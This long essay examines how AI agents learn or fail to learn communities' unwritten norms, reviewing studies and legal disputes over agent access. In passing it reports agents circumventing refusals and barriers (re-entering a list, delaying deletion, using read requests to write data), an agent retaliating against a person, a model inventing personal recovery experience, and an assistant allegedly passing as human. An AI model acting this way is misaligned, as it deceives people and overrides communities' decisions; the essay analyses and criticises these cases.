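Language-model agents pick up unwritten norms only partly. They follow many familiar norms when reminded but often ignore them otherwise, and they are poor at inferring unfamiliar norms from a group's behavior. Most of Goffman's obligations are unwritten, so a community can't count on an agent to behave well just because it was trained on a great deal of text about people who do.

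### How a newcomer is supposed to learn

One theory suggests that agents should pick up unwritten norms fairly well. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) explains norms through sanctions. It defines a convention as any pattern that people reproduce mainly because others already do, whether or not anyone enforces it. Sanctioning can itself be a convention, and a norm exists when such a convention, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages an act or discourages its opposite. For example, standing back from the till is a norm because shoppers in general give disapproving looks to people who don't, and they do so because other shoppers do.

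A customer who sees someone else get a hard look, or hears about it later, also learns what people in the shop will put up with. Leibo and colleagues include this kind of learning in their definition of an actor that is sensitive to sanctions. Suppose the actor has a memory *m* in which somebody performs act *a*, and let *m′* be the same memory except that another person disapproves of the act. In simplified form, the actor is sensitive to the sanction if *p*(*a* | *m′*) < *p*(*a* | *m*), meaning that remembering the disapproval makes it less likely to perform *a*, no matter who performed it in the memory.

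A community can state its explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, in words that all its members use, but it cannot do this for implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation or how much to tip. People mostly agree about particular cases of an implicit norm, but each would give a different rule. Explicit and implicit norms can also conflict, as on a road where the speed limit is 65 miles an hour and everyone drives at 75.

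Leibo and colleagues use language models to explain how people follow norms. A language model continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. They propose that people choose their actions in a similar way, as if asking themselves what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does here. They call this predictive pattern completion. An explicit norm affects the answer when a person recalls it, whereas long practice has built an implicit norm into the network that produces the answer. The nearest equivalents in a language model are, respectively, a rule in its prompt and a pattern it learned in training.

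The theory predicts that newcomers will adopt a group's norms if they understand which acts are sanctions and complete patterns much as the group does. People can fail to recognize sanctions too. The paper retells how Briggs, an anthropologist living with Inuit people in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings about showing emotion in public until her hosts resorted to stronger ones.

This implies that language models should handle familiar norms fairly easily. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Safety researchers once thought this hard to specify, but a language model can already infer that somebody probably owns the phone. A model should also be able to learn an unfamiliar norm from examples, as long as it can detect disapproval. Otherwise, it may copy whatever the group does often, including things that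 nobody in the group cares about.

### A group that answers with silence

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether a newcomer could learn a secret rule by placing it among agents that enforced it. They define normative competence as the ability to work out which norms a group enforces and to follow them. Two agents running on GPT-5-nano discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with the newcomer, which ran on Gemma-3 4B, a small model that got more answers right when it could read the others' reasoning. The newcomer mostly watched at first, but had to take part more as the discussions progressed. The other agents shared their reasoning if its latest message followed the rule, and otherwise replied "No response." without explaining why.

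Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules, one at a time. They adapted 38 from instructions in an existing test of obedience to prompts, such as including a check mark, staying under 30 words or opening with "Great question!" The other ten required invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of every message or "drendal" instead of "and". They chose silly rules so that no newcomer could know them from training. They add that human groups also enforce arbitrary rules, such as dress codes, often through silence or avoidance without naming the offence.

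A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions hardly ever followed the rule, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit gives a model past transcripts and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
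- Infer + Edit first describes the group's criteria in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit.
- Contrastive compares messages from established members with newcomer messages that met a refusal, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them.
- Theory of Mind records what the newcomer thinks the rule is and what each of the others seems to think it is, then revises its guess after every discussion.

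The modules helped a good deal overall. Direct Edit was the most reliable, with an average compliance of 61.4 per cent, although it produces no description of the rule. Infer + Edit reached 63.3 per cent on Gemma 4 31B but only 5.9 per cent on Qwen3 8B, probably because one bad description of the rule spoils every later edit.

Part of the improvement may have come from hints in the prompts. The memory-only newcomer's instructions were to restart the conversation if others avoided it, with no mention of a rule. The prompts for Infer + Edit, Contrastive and Theory of Mind state that the group has a rule, and those for Theory of Mind add that it concerns surface conventions such as symbols and formatting. Even the Direct Edit prompt includes an instruction to match the others. The memory-only newcomer may therefore have failed because it didn't look for a rule. A developer could partly fix this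 by adding a sentence to an agent's instructions.

Success also depended heavily on what the rule required. The averages below cover all the modules and the models that ran them.

| What the rule required | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| A small local change, such as adding a symbol or a fixed phrase | 61% |
| An invented word added, or a set opening or ending | About 45% |
| A word used at least a certain number of times | 42% |
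| Control over the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| An invented word in place of an ordinary one | 30% |
| An exact count, such as using a word exactly twice | 17% |

The newcomer complied 79 per cent of the time when it had to include a check mark, but only 5.9 per cent of the time when it had to use the word "true" exactly twice. Some of these failures were probably counting errors, since an agent can guess a rule correctly and still miscount. Others look like quirks of the particular model. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B opened with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the rule called for it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6 per cent of the time, though the two rules differ only in the required word.

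### Copying the quirks along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce. For example, everyone might have to include a smiley face, while one member also writes in lower case and another uses too many exclamation marks. A competent newcomer would adopt the smiley face but not the individual habits.

The newcomers tended to copy the group's quirks along with its rule. Those that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks, and many copied the quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one case the group required only a lightning-bolt symbol, but the module inferred that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also made up a purpose for each, such as marking paragraphs. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which take refusals into account, copied fewer quirks but still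 copied some.

A careful observer could have ruled out a quirk as a norm when only one member had it. If one member writes in lower case, the other doesn't, and both still get answers, the group can't be requiring lower case. Goffman's idea of negatively eventful norms implies that a newcomer usually learns little from watching people keep a norm, but here the differences between well-behaved members showed which habits weren't required.

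The researchers next gave copying a downside. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told both it and its module about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or working through the alphabet in alliterative sentences. Compliance and accuracy both fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model, although the newcomer could have dropped the sonnet to leave room for the rule and an answer. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in a module, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models kept copying indiscriminately. They contrast the models with preschool children, who in a 2016 study by Keupp and others copied pointless actions less when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

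On a real mailing list, much of this copying would merely look odd. Copying a regular who teases the moderators would be worse, because the moderators may tolerate teasing only from someone they have known for years. Goffman's account predicts this problem, since the same remark can be friendly from one person and an intrusion from another.

### How much the small models and silly rules explain

The newcomer was a very small model by the standards of late 2026, although the model in the module did most of the learning. Compliance depended heavily on that second model's ability, averaging 68.5 per cent for modules running on Gemma 4 31B and about 35 per cent for those running on Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. Stronger models would probably follow more of the rules. It is less clear that they would copy fewer quirks, since the best rule-followers in this experiment copied the most. Somebody should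 repeat the test with the strongest current models, which are far more capable than these.

The Contrastive module's editing prompt specifies plain text with no special characters, yet about a third of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji. This conflict could also explain some of the module's zero scores.

The rules are arbitrary, which probably makes models look worse than they would on a forum. Someone who sees shoppers standing back from a till can guess that they are protecting somebody's PIN, and so work out how to behave at a cash machine, whereas nothing about a multiple-choice question could lead anyone to guess "gramblix".

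The experiment was easier than real life in other respects. Every member responded to every breach with an immediate refusal, whereas forum members let many breaches pass, and a post may go unanswered only because they are offline. The rules were also easy to state once somebody had found them, so they were not implicit norms in Leibo and colleagues' sense. An agent that can learn to add a check mark may still not know how familiar to be with a stranger.

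### Telling an agent what walkers already do

If agents can't work out a tacit norm, people can try to work it out for them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, did this for an encounter rather like the one beside Goffman's scaffolding. Two players at keyboards control a pedestrian and a vehicle, and each tries to cross an intersection first. A round lasts about six seconds. Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains another 50. If they collide, both lose their points and incur a penalty of 100 points for the vehicle and 150 for the pedestrian. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds played by 96 people.

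They then let five language models take over from a human player at 6,924 points in the recordings. Each model chose the player's speed for two seconds while the opponent repeated its recorded movements, and a network trained on the human rounds estimated how likely the model was to collide and how likely it was to cross first. When the prompt only described the game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick had a higher estimated risk of collision than people and no better chance of crossing first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had a better chance of crossing first but also a higher risk of collision, and GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but gave way too readily.

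Yang and colleagues compared good rounds with bad ones and identified three principles. The first, outcome predictability, means that both players can tell early on who will cross first. They measured uncertainty by the entropy *h* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where the *pᵢ* are the probabilities that the pedestrian crosses first, that the vehicle does, or that they collide. The entropy is about 1.58 when all three are equally likely, and about 0.57 when one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each. It fell quickly in smooth rounds and stayed high until late in rounds that ended in a collision. Goffman's walker who moves to one side and conspicuously stays there similarly reduces the uncertainty of the person coming the other way.

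Value alignment means that one player claims priority and the other yields. The researchers gave each player an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. In good rounds the two angles added up to about 90°. The total was lower when both pushed ahead and higher when both hung back. Advantage awareness means taking account of who is better placed. The player with the better position or speed usually went first, and the vehicle had a further advantage because it had less to lose in a collision.

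Adding these principles to the prompt improved the balance between safety and assertiveness in all five models. Language models were too slow to play people live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash's decisions under different prompts. When playing with human partners, the program based on the three principles achieved a combined score nearly four times that of the program based on the plain prompt, and 43 per cent higher than the average for two human players. Its human partners averaged 68 points, more than with any other program.

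The fourfold figure overstates the effect of the principles. A single collision leaves the pair 250 points down, so a reckless program is easy to beat. Another program, whose prompt included none of the three principles and simply ranked avoiding collisions above crossing first, came within 12 per cent of the best program's score. That implies a score about three and a half times the plain program's.

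The game's principles also differ from most norms, because players lose points for a collision whether or not anybody disapproves. They may be closer to good strategy than to manners. They were still hard to learn by example. Programs trained to imitate the human rounds never matched the best human round, and those trained only on the smoothest rounds did worse than those also trained on clumsy ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the programs trained only on smooth rounds had never learned how to recover when coordination failed.

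Advantage awareness mattered most when a program met a copy of itself. Without it, the copies had trouble taking different roles and scored worse. Agents online often meet others running on the same model, so advantage awareness could matter well beyond traffic. But the researchers, not the programs, discovered the principles from thousands of recorded rounds, and doing the same for a busy forum would take similar work.

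### Knowing a norm without using it

A model trained on millions of pages of human writing should already know familiar norms such as queuing. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on such norms while running an ordinary errand. In each of 550 simulated scenes, a model sees a first-person picture, receives a goal and plans a series of actions. It can reach the goal by following the norm or by breaking it, for example by using a pedestrian crossing or cutting across the road. Several of the norms protect what Goffman would call territories, such as a place in a queue, a private room or another person's belongings.

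The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. With no mention of norms, the models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. A general cue, such as a reminder about traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. The change was greatest where models had almost never complied. They stayed out of private rooms in 0.7 per cent of trials without a cue and in 71.3 per cent when given the rule.

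The models never washed a used dish unless a cue prompted them, perhaps because they took the request literally and treated the job as done. A person might make the same mistake in a stranger's kitchen, so it is more forgivable than walking into a private room, which a person would rarely do. Even with the specific rule, the models met both the goal and the norm in only about half the trials. In those trials they seldom overlooked the norm, but more often broke it to complete the errand or gave up the errand to follow it.

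A further comparison, using only Gemini 3 Pro, suggests that the model already knew the norms but failed to notice which facts made them relevant. When a person described the relevant facts of the scene without stating any norm, compliance rose from 21.6 to 67.1 per cent, almost as high as the 70.4 per cent it reached with the specific rule. Giving the model five general norms from a database of 150,000 entries raised compliance only to 24.5 per cent. The descriptions did give the model considerable help, since whoever wrote them had already picked out what mattered. A small model trained to write similar cues from the picture and the goal raised compliance to 50.2 per cent.

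This fits the ethnomethodologists' complaint about Goffman's definitions, which don't explain how a street cleaner tells somebody's bed from litter.

An older test also found that models could interpret a scene correctly and still misjudge how to act in it. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from one person's viewpoint. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the person filming has to weigh helping against staying safe. People chose both the best action and the best reason for it 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than 70 per cent of model errors came from reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent from misreading the video.

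These scores are more than a year old, and Rezaei and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, choosing situations in which norms conflict and removing questions that models could answer without watching the video. All their annotators were in the United States, so the right answers may partly reflect American manners. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent when it could consult five similar cases from the collection. General norms had barely helped Gemini 3 Pro in the simulated errands, so agents may learn more from worked cases than from rules, but the two tests differ too much to settle the question.

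### A norm that an agent should not follow

Some communities have norms that an agent cannot honestly follow. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, found several in Reddit forums for people recovering from opioid use. They took 17,341 posts from five forums and had GPT-4 write replies, which they did not post. They compiled a list of norms from the forums' written rules, from differences between comments that members rated highly and those they rated poorly, and from 61 earlier papers. They used a second language model, which they checked against human judgements, to classify whether each reply complied.

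GPT-4 followed two widely shared rules in most replies, avoiding self-promotion in 98.8 per cent and respecting people's anonymity in 94.4 per cent. But 35 per cent of replies gave prescriptive advice, such as specific doses, which the forums' written rules forbid. About 40 per cent offered the wrong kind of support, for example by giving information to someone who wanted comfort. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

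The more lasting finding is that 30 per cent of the replies invented personal experience of recovery, which members of these forums value in advice. One claimed, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself", referring to Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction. Another described starting on a dose that was too high and advised the reader to try a lower one. The automatic judge counted invented experience as compliance, so a model that invented less would have scored worse.

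The replies also picked up the forums' slang, including "addicts" and "clean". Clinical experts on the team considered these words stigmatising in an AI-generated reply, though members sometimes use them jokingly among themselves. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, the model recognised the situation but wrongly answered the question of what kind of person it was. It completed the pattern as a fellow member would, much as Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" because a seller would normally be at home.

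### Why passing one test says little about another

These studies suggest that knowing a familiar norm, acting on it unprompted and inferring an unfamiliar one are different abilities. NormAct gives the best evidence that the first two differ, because the same models in the same scenes complied far more often once somebody mentioned the norm. Wynn and colleagues' experiment suggests that inferring a norm is also a separate ability. Its established members ran on GPT-5-nano and kept the rules because their prompts stated them, but modules running on the same model that had to infer the rules complied only about a third of the time. No study has yet measured all three abilities in one agent, so they may improve together.

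A developer therefore learns little about how an agent will behave on a forum by asking it about etiquette. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh even though its instructions contained a general rule against behaving badly. A better test would be to give the agent a task it can finish faster by breaking a norm that its instructions don't mention.

Communities can make norms easier for agents to learn without waiting for better models, or for the institutions that some researchers want to build to tell agents what the norms are. Silence and bare refusals are the hardest sanctions to learn from, because an agent has to guess both that it has offended and how. If a maintainer instead writes "we keep these tasks for beginners", the agent only has to read and remember the sentence. It can then apply the same reason to other beginners' tasks, even if nobody has labelled them.

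## Should the obligations be written down, and who should set them?

Communities should write down the obligations that could cause lasting harm if agents broke them, and can leave many of the others unwritten. Either way, the people who have to live with a norm should have a say in it. That is hard to arrange, because a written rule gives power to whoever writes it, and an unwritten one tends to favour people who already feel at home in the community.

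### Roads, pavements and someone to ask

Unwritten norms suit pavements because people do more there than walk. As Goffman noted, they also shop, eat and talk, and one informal order serves all these activities. Forum members may likewise fix a bug in one thread and mourn a friend in the next. A rule such as "keep replies short and factual" would suit the first thread but be callous in the second. Members who rely on tact can handle both and change their habits without a vote.

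Writing a rule down can also weaken the obligation behind it. Goffman thought that many motorists saw nothing wrong with breaking a rule if they weren't caught. A driver who parks on a yellow line thinks about the traffic warden, but if he blocked a doorway on foot he would think about the people trying to get out. An agent that has learned to satisfy a rule book may behave like these motorists and treat whatever the book omits as allowed. On this view, developers should train agents to infer a group's norms from its behaviour, though current models do this unreliably.

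The case for written rules rests on a comparison with road traffic. An agent that can send out a home address within seconds resembles a motorist more than a pedestrian, because it can do serious damage before anyone can stop it. Goffman described road rules as explicit and nearly exhaustive. They are also much the same from one country to the next, so a visitor can drive on her first day. An agent that visits 200 sites in an afternoon is in a similar position, because it has no time to learn each site's habits. Goffman also thought road rules made relatively little distinction by sex, class, age, race or wealth.

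But even driving takes some tact. At a busy junction with four stop signs, drivers sometimes ignore the signs and wave one another through to keep traffic moving. A fleet of cars that always obeyed the signs might jam the junction.

Neither tact nor a rule book settles a question nobody has faced before. Suppose a baker tells her agent to find cheaper flour. One supplier offers a discount if the agent posts a bad review of a competitor. Another has lost stock in a flood and asks for early payment. Her instructions cover neither request, and she could not have listed everything that might come up. A human employee would consider what people in the trade find acceptable and, if still unsure, ask a colleague or a trade association.

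Some researchers want to build institutions that agents could ask in the same way. Members of a community, or people they choose, would agree on what to permit and rule on a set of example cases. An agent would send its question to a service based on those rulings and get an answer in time to act on it. People would decide the cases that the rulings left open. Agents could ask the service whether and where to post, which would spare the forum volunteer her 5,000 identical questions. Every agent would also get the same answer, so agents and people would know what to expect of one another.

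Such a service would probably be a language model with the community's rules in its prompt. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) find this arrangement inadequate on its own for content moderation. The model's developer supplies instructions that take priority over the community's, so a moderator who thinks she is setting a rule is only adding an instruction that the developer's can override. Volunteers who stop deciding cases also lose the knowledge of their community that made their decisions good. They may reword their guidelines to keep the model from misapplying them, and then the norms drift towards whatever the software handles well.

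Neumann and colleagues offer arguments rather than an experiment, and better models may overcome some of the technical weaknesses they list. Moderators would probably lose more practice as models improved, because they would have less reason to check the answers. Neumann and colleagues also argue that a language model cannot take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist people who can. A service that answers agents should therefore give its reasons and name a person who hears appeals.

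Some researchers who favour such institutions also want agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to trade with a firm that ignores court orders. Sanctions from ordinary participants sustain many norms. But MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was apparently intended to punish perceived bad conduct, so agents should at most be free to withhold their own business or report a problem to a moderator.

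A community can choose among these approaches partly by considering whether a mistake can be corrected after it happens. If an agent asks a clumsy question on a forum, a regular can tell it so and the thread moves on, but nobody can retract an address once an agent has sent it out. A rule about addresses is therefore worth writing even if a rule about tone is not. An institution that answers questions costs money to run, so it makes more sense for a trade association or a large platform than for a forum with forty members.

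### One norm in three forms

The differences are easier to see with a single norm, that an agent should not try another entrance after a refusal. Suppose a gardening forum has turned away an agent called Fern. The members may simply expect Fern to stay away. They may publish a policy that says "An agent we have refused may not apply again". Or they may use an access file such as robots.txt, in which one line names Fern and the next closes every page to it. Fern tries to comply, but it follows any written text literally.

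| What happens next | Shared expectation | Written policy | Access file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern emails the members one by one | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fern reads a copy of the forum on another site | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fern's principal sends a second agent, Moss, to apply | Forbidden, if Moss knows of the refusal | Unclear | Allowed |
| A new copy of Fern arrives with no memory of the refusal | No warning | No warning, unless the policy names Fern | Forbidden |
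| The forum refused Fern over a typing error, and Fern corrects it and reapplies | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the forum has listed Fern |

If Fern writes to the members privately, it complies with the policy but defeats its purpose, which was to let them talk without an agent. The typing error causes the opposite problem, because Fern complies with the policy and stays away from a forum where it would have been welcome. A shared expectation handles both cases correctly because people apply it with its purpose in mind, but it does not help a copy of Fern that has no record of the refusal. The access file works best in that situation, since every copy reads it before entering, at any hour, without a moderator's help.

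The file's main weakness is that it has no place to give a reason for a restriction. Fern cannot tell whether the members object to agents in general, to Fern's behavior or to the load on their server, so it cannot know whether an email would be welcome. A fuller signal could state the reason, the activities it covers, an end date and an address for appeals. It would still depend on agents identifying themselves honestly. DCN, a publishers' group, supported Amazon against Perplexity in a dispute partly over whether Perplexity's browser passed itself off as a human visitor, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing*.

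Physical barriers can fail in the same way as literal rules, because they block only the routes that somebody thought of. The agents on DSE Wiki got around theirs by using read requests to write data.

The forum also has to decide whom it is refusing. If it refuses only Fern, the principal can send Moss. If it refuses the principal altogether, she can't come in person to ask about her roses. The policy should probably cover any agent that acts for her, under any name, and let her join as herself.

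American courts have disagreed over this question in Amazon's case. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, the judge who barred Perplexity's assistant in March 2026 treated the customer's permission and Amazon's permission as separate requirements. She held that Amazon's letter telling Perplexity to stop ended any access Perplexity could claim through its customers. For a few months, the norm against trying another entrance nearly had the force of law. Perplexity objected that the ruling would let any platform block outside agents regardless of what users wanted.

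Kieran McCarthy, a guest writer on Eric Goldman's law blog, had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort". His *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the appeals court seemed to agree. The court held in August that the customer is the one who enters the store, which meant that Amazon had sent its letter to the wrong party. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

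The judges did not find this obvious. At the hearing in June, one of them suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. If a lodger lends her key to a friend whom the landlord has told to stay away, most people would blame them both, the friend for coming and the lodger for helping. With a shared expectation, people can blame more than one party in this way, but the court had to decide who had "accessed" a computer within the meaning of a 1986 law.

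Amazon's written policy had a similar gap. Its conditions of use require agents to act transparently, but PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon acknowledged the conditions bind only its own users. They therefore did not bind the company that had decided how the assistant identified itself.

### When breaking a norm is right

An agent that always obeyed would sometimes do harm. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to cross because the light is green. The dog sees a car running the red light and moves the other way. They define disobedience as intentional violation of a norm and argue that whoever enforces the norm has to distinguish four types.

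Three of the four types of rule-breaking can look identical from the roadside. A driverless taxi speeds along an empty road to arrive sooner, hoping nobody notices, which the paper calls direct disobedience. Another taxi speeds without hiding it because its passenger is having a medical emergency, and it expects the authorities to cancel the fine. This is a justified exception. A third car always speeds because its owner wants people to know he can afford the fines, which makes him a troll. The fourth type is civil disobedience. For example, activists on a platform that bans nudity openly post pictures that teach women to examine their breasts for cancer, accept the bans that follow, and hope the platform will change its rule.

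The four types call for different responses. The enforcer punishes direct disobedience and checks whether its monitoring is good enough. It waives the penalty for a justified exception but keeps the breach on record and the rule in force. It punishes civil disobedience but also logs the protest as a reason to reconsider the rule. It punishes trolls and may adjust the penalties, but it disregards their breaches when considering whether to reform the rule. If the evidence contradicts an agent's justification, the enforcer treats the case as direct disobedience. Keeping waived breaches on record seems especially useful, because repeated waivers of the same rule can show a forum that it needs a better one.

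The scheme would class Velvet Vale with the taxi whose violation was meant to go unnoticed, rather than with civil disobedients, who break rules openly from the start. Velvet Vale did introduce itself openly, but only after reading the list for weeks despite a refusal. The agents that named their wiki pages to delay deletion belong with the taxi too.

The norm against trying another entrance also has justified exceptions. Suppose Fern notices that the gardening forum's sign-up page is exposing members' passwords. Writing to the administrator at home would be another entrance, but the administrator would certainly want to know. Fern should say that the forum has refused it, explain why it is writing anyway, and then leave.

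Slavkovik and colleagues also propose a way for an agent to decide whether to disobey. The agent compares its options in pairs and gives every reason two weights. The justifying weight, JW(*a* ∥ *b*), measures how strongly the reasons support choosing *a* over *b*. The requiring weight, RW(*a* ∥ *b*), measures how strongly they count against choosing *b*. Option *a* is acceptable if JW(*a* ∥ *b*) ≥ RW(*b* ∥ *a*), and decisive, meaning the agent ought to choose it, if RW(*a* ∥ *b*) > JW(*b* ∥ *a*).

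In the paper's example, an agent weighs posting a banned health image in open protest against obeying the ban. Protest is acceptable by 8 to 3 and decisive by 5 to 4. If the agent weighted the loss of its account one point higher, the second comparison would be tied at 5, and protest would be permissible but no longer required. The numbers are only illustrations, and the paper does not explain how an agent should arrive at real ones, so an agent that wants to break a rule could easily add a point to justify doing so.

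Agents should also leave civil disobedience to people for another reason. Civil disobedience earns respect partly because the protester accepts the penalty. When a platform bans an agent, the principal loses the account, and the agent's other copies keep running. Since the principal bears the penalty, they should decide whether to protest.

The scheme assumes that the enforcer makes no mistakes. Slavkovik and colleagues leave appeals to future work and omit whistleblowers, who may have good reason to stay anonymous. They warn that platform operators may be tempted to replace norms with hard limits, because breaches are much easier to make impossible online than in a street. A limit that nobody can break also blocks justified exceptions, such as a guide dog where dogs are banned, and hides the protests that would have shown that a rule was bad.

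### Order for some people

In "The Interaction Order", Goffman warned that what some people see as desirable order can feel to others like exclusion and repression. Sociologists have since documented this in detail, and Smith reviews their work, including Carol Gardner's study of the harassment that women recorded in their diaries. Gardner was developing Goffman's remark that people in public places view a woman as an incomplete participation unit, as though someone were missing from her side.

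Elijah Anderson studied white people's wariness towards Black men they don't know. He found that segregation had become less about separate places and more about a social border that a Black person carries everywhere. He also found exceptions, such as food courts, where all kinds of people mix fairly easily. Anne Rawls and Waverly Duck describe how people treat Black people as out of place, and even call the police on them, in a waffle house, a Starbucks and their own mother's front yard. They argue that American society has two interaction orders, one white and one Black, with different assumptions about proper conduct. Two people can then behave well by their own standards and still think each other rude.

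These findings count against simply training agents to absorb tacit norms. An agent that learned whom to greet and whom to watch from a neighbourhood's behaviour would also learn the neighbourhood's prejudices. Online, a seller's agent might favour buyers whose messages "sound normal" and so turn away people who write in a dialect or a second language. Because the rule would be unwritten, nobody could point to it and object. Written rules can be challenged in this way, although a fair rule may still be enforced unfairly.

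Goffman's own viewpoint adds to the difficulty. Smith observes that many of his examples feature a man, presumably white and middle-class, who walks warily through a city. Goffman wrote that such people hide their concern about footsteps behind them, while people on "ghetto streets" show it openly. He may have been mocking middle-class fear rather than sharing it, but Smith thinks the two are hard to tell apart.

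Critics have argued since 1970 about whether this makes his sociology conservative. Smith and Jacobsen, in *Misgivings about Goffman*, trace the charge to Alvin Gouldner, who thought Goffman avoided questions of power and so accommodated existing arrangements. Charles Edgley and Ronny Turner replied that Gouldner and his followers were blaming Goffman for the society he described. Mary Rogers found a theory of power implicit in Goffman's books, in which people control others by controlling information, access and perceptions of a situation.

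Goffman conceded part of the charge. He wrote that his analysis "does not catch at the differences between the advantaged and disadvantaged classes". He added that people who wanted to wake others to their true interests had much to do, and that he meant only to "sneak in and watch the way the people snore". He stayed out of the student protests at Berkeley, but in 1970 he supported a campaign to abolish involuntary mental hospitalisation. Smith and Jacobsen think it is futile to look for his real politics.

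In agent design, Goffman's politics matter less than how designers use his descriptions. He could record that higher-ranking people have larger territories without approving of it, but a developer who builds agents to give important customers more room has turned that observation into a policy. Gouldner's charge would be fairer against that developer than it was against Goffman.

In the same address, Goffman suggested that sociologists who wanted to be useful to society should study people in authority who "give official imprint to versions of reality". Platforms now give that imprint when they decide which agents count as polite visitors and which as intruders.

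### Who bears the cost of a rule against agents

A large shop can present a ban on rival agents as a matter of good manners. Goffman's remark about the even-handedness of road rules suggests checking whether the same rule would apply to the shop's own agent. A cap on requests that binds every agent passes this check. A rule that lets the shop's own agent compare products on the site but forbids a rival's to do so protects a business. The appeals court thought that an order barring Perplexity's assistant "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. Mozilla, which also has an interest in the matter because it makes a browser, objects in *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet* to using security laws to control how people use the web.

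Bans can also hurt people the rule-makers did not consider. ACLU's *Sigificant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* points out that Amazon's argument would cover any tool that automates a task on a user's behalf with her consent, not just AI. This point is especially strong for disabled customers. A man with a severe tremor may need software to fill in a delivery form, and a blind woman may want an agent to describe the goods and press the buttons. For them, the agent is less like a servant than like a guide dog, which a shop admits despite its rule against dogs.

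An exception for disabled customers could force them to reveal a medical condition to every shop they visit. It would be better to base the rule on conduct, such as the number of requests an agent makes, than on whether a person or a program is using the site. The blind woman could then use her agent without disclosing that she is blind.

A forum that wants only human company cannot use this solution, because its members object to agents however well they behave. Bianca Wylie argues in *It's Not Illegal, But It's Rude* (In the Meantime) that a handful of distant technology companies should not set cultural norms, since they don't have to deal with the friction their products cause. Her essay is mainly about workplaces and advertises her workshops on AI etiquette, but the point applies to forums too. A bereavement group can exclude an agent without proving that it would do harm, because members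 come for the company of others who have lost somebody, which an agent cannot provide.

Wylie also thinks people cannot settle such rules permanently, and human-only communities will probably have to make exceptions. Someone who can type only a few words at a time may need software to turn them into a paragraph. NumPy already allows AI for translation, and a similar exception could cover this use. The case for excluding agents is weaker when a group controls something people need, such as the only good source of advice on a rare disease. Such a group could keep its conversations human-only and publish its advice on a page that agents may read.

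Enforcement can also be unfair. Members who suspect that an agent has joined will look for writing that seems odd, and much of it will come from people writing in a second language. Like the people Rawls and Duck describe, these writers may have to justify their presence in a place where they have every right to be. A moderator should therefore have better evidence than an unusual style before asking anyone to prove they are human.

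### Can anyone wrong an agent?

If someone cuts in front of an agent that is buying concert tickets, the person it is buying for loses her place. Goffman's scheme already separates the claimant from the agent who acts for her, and the appeals court's view of Perplexity's assistant as a tool fits this distinction well. On this account, an agent has no territory of its own and looks after its principal's.

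A principal who sends 300 agents to a queue still has only one claim. An agent can give up a turn as a favour only if its principal would want it to. People may stare at an agent as much as they like, but if they trick it into revealing its instructions or memory, they pry into the affairs of the person it serves. A forum that refuses an agent by mistake owes the principal a hearing, though the agent may deliver the appeal.

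The law is not yet settled. EFF quotes the appeals court as saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for such agents. According to Stockopedia, another judge asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not need to answer, because it could attribute the access to the customer.

Some agents have complained on their own behalf, including MJ Rathbun and the agent that Wikipedia banned. These complaints are weak evidence that anybody wronged the agents, because a model trained on people's writing will produce what a person would write after a rejection, just as Muse wrote that it was at home.

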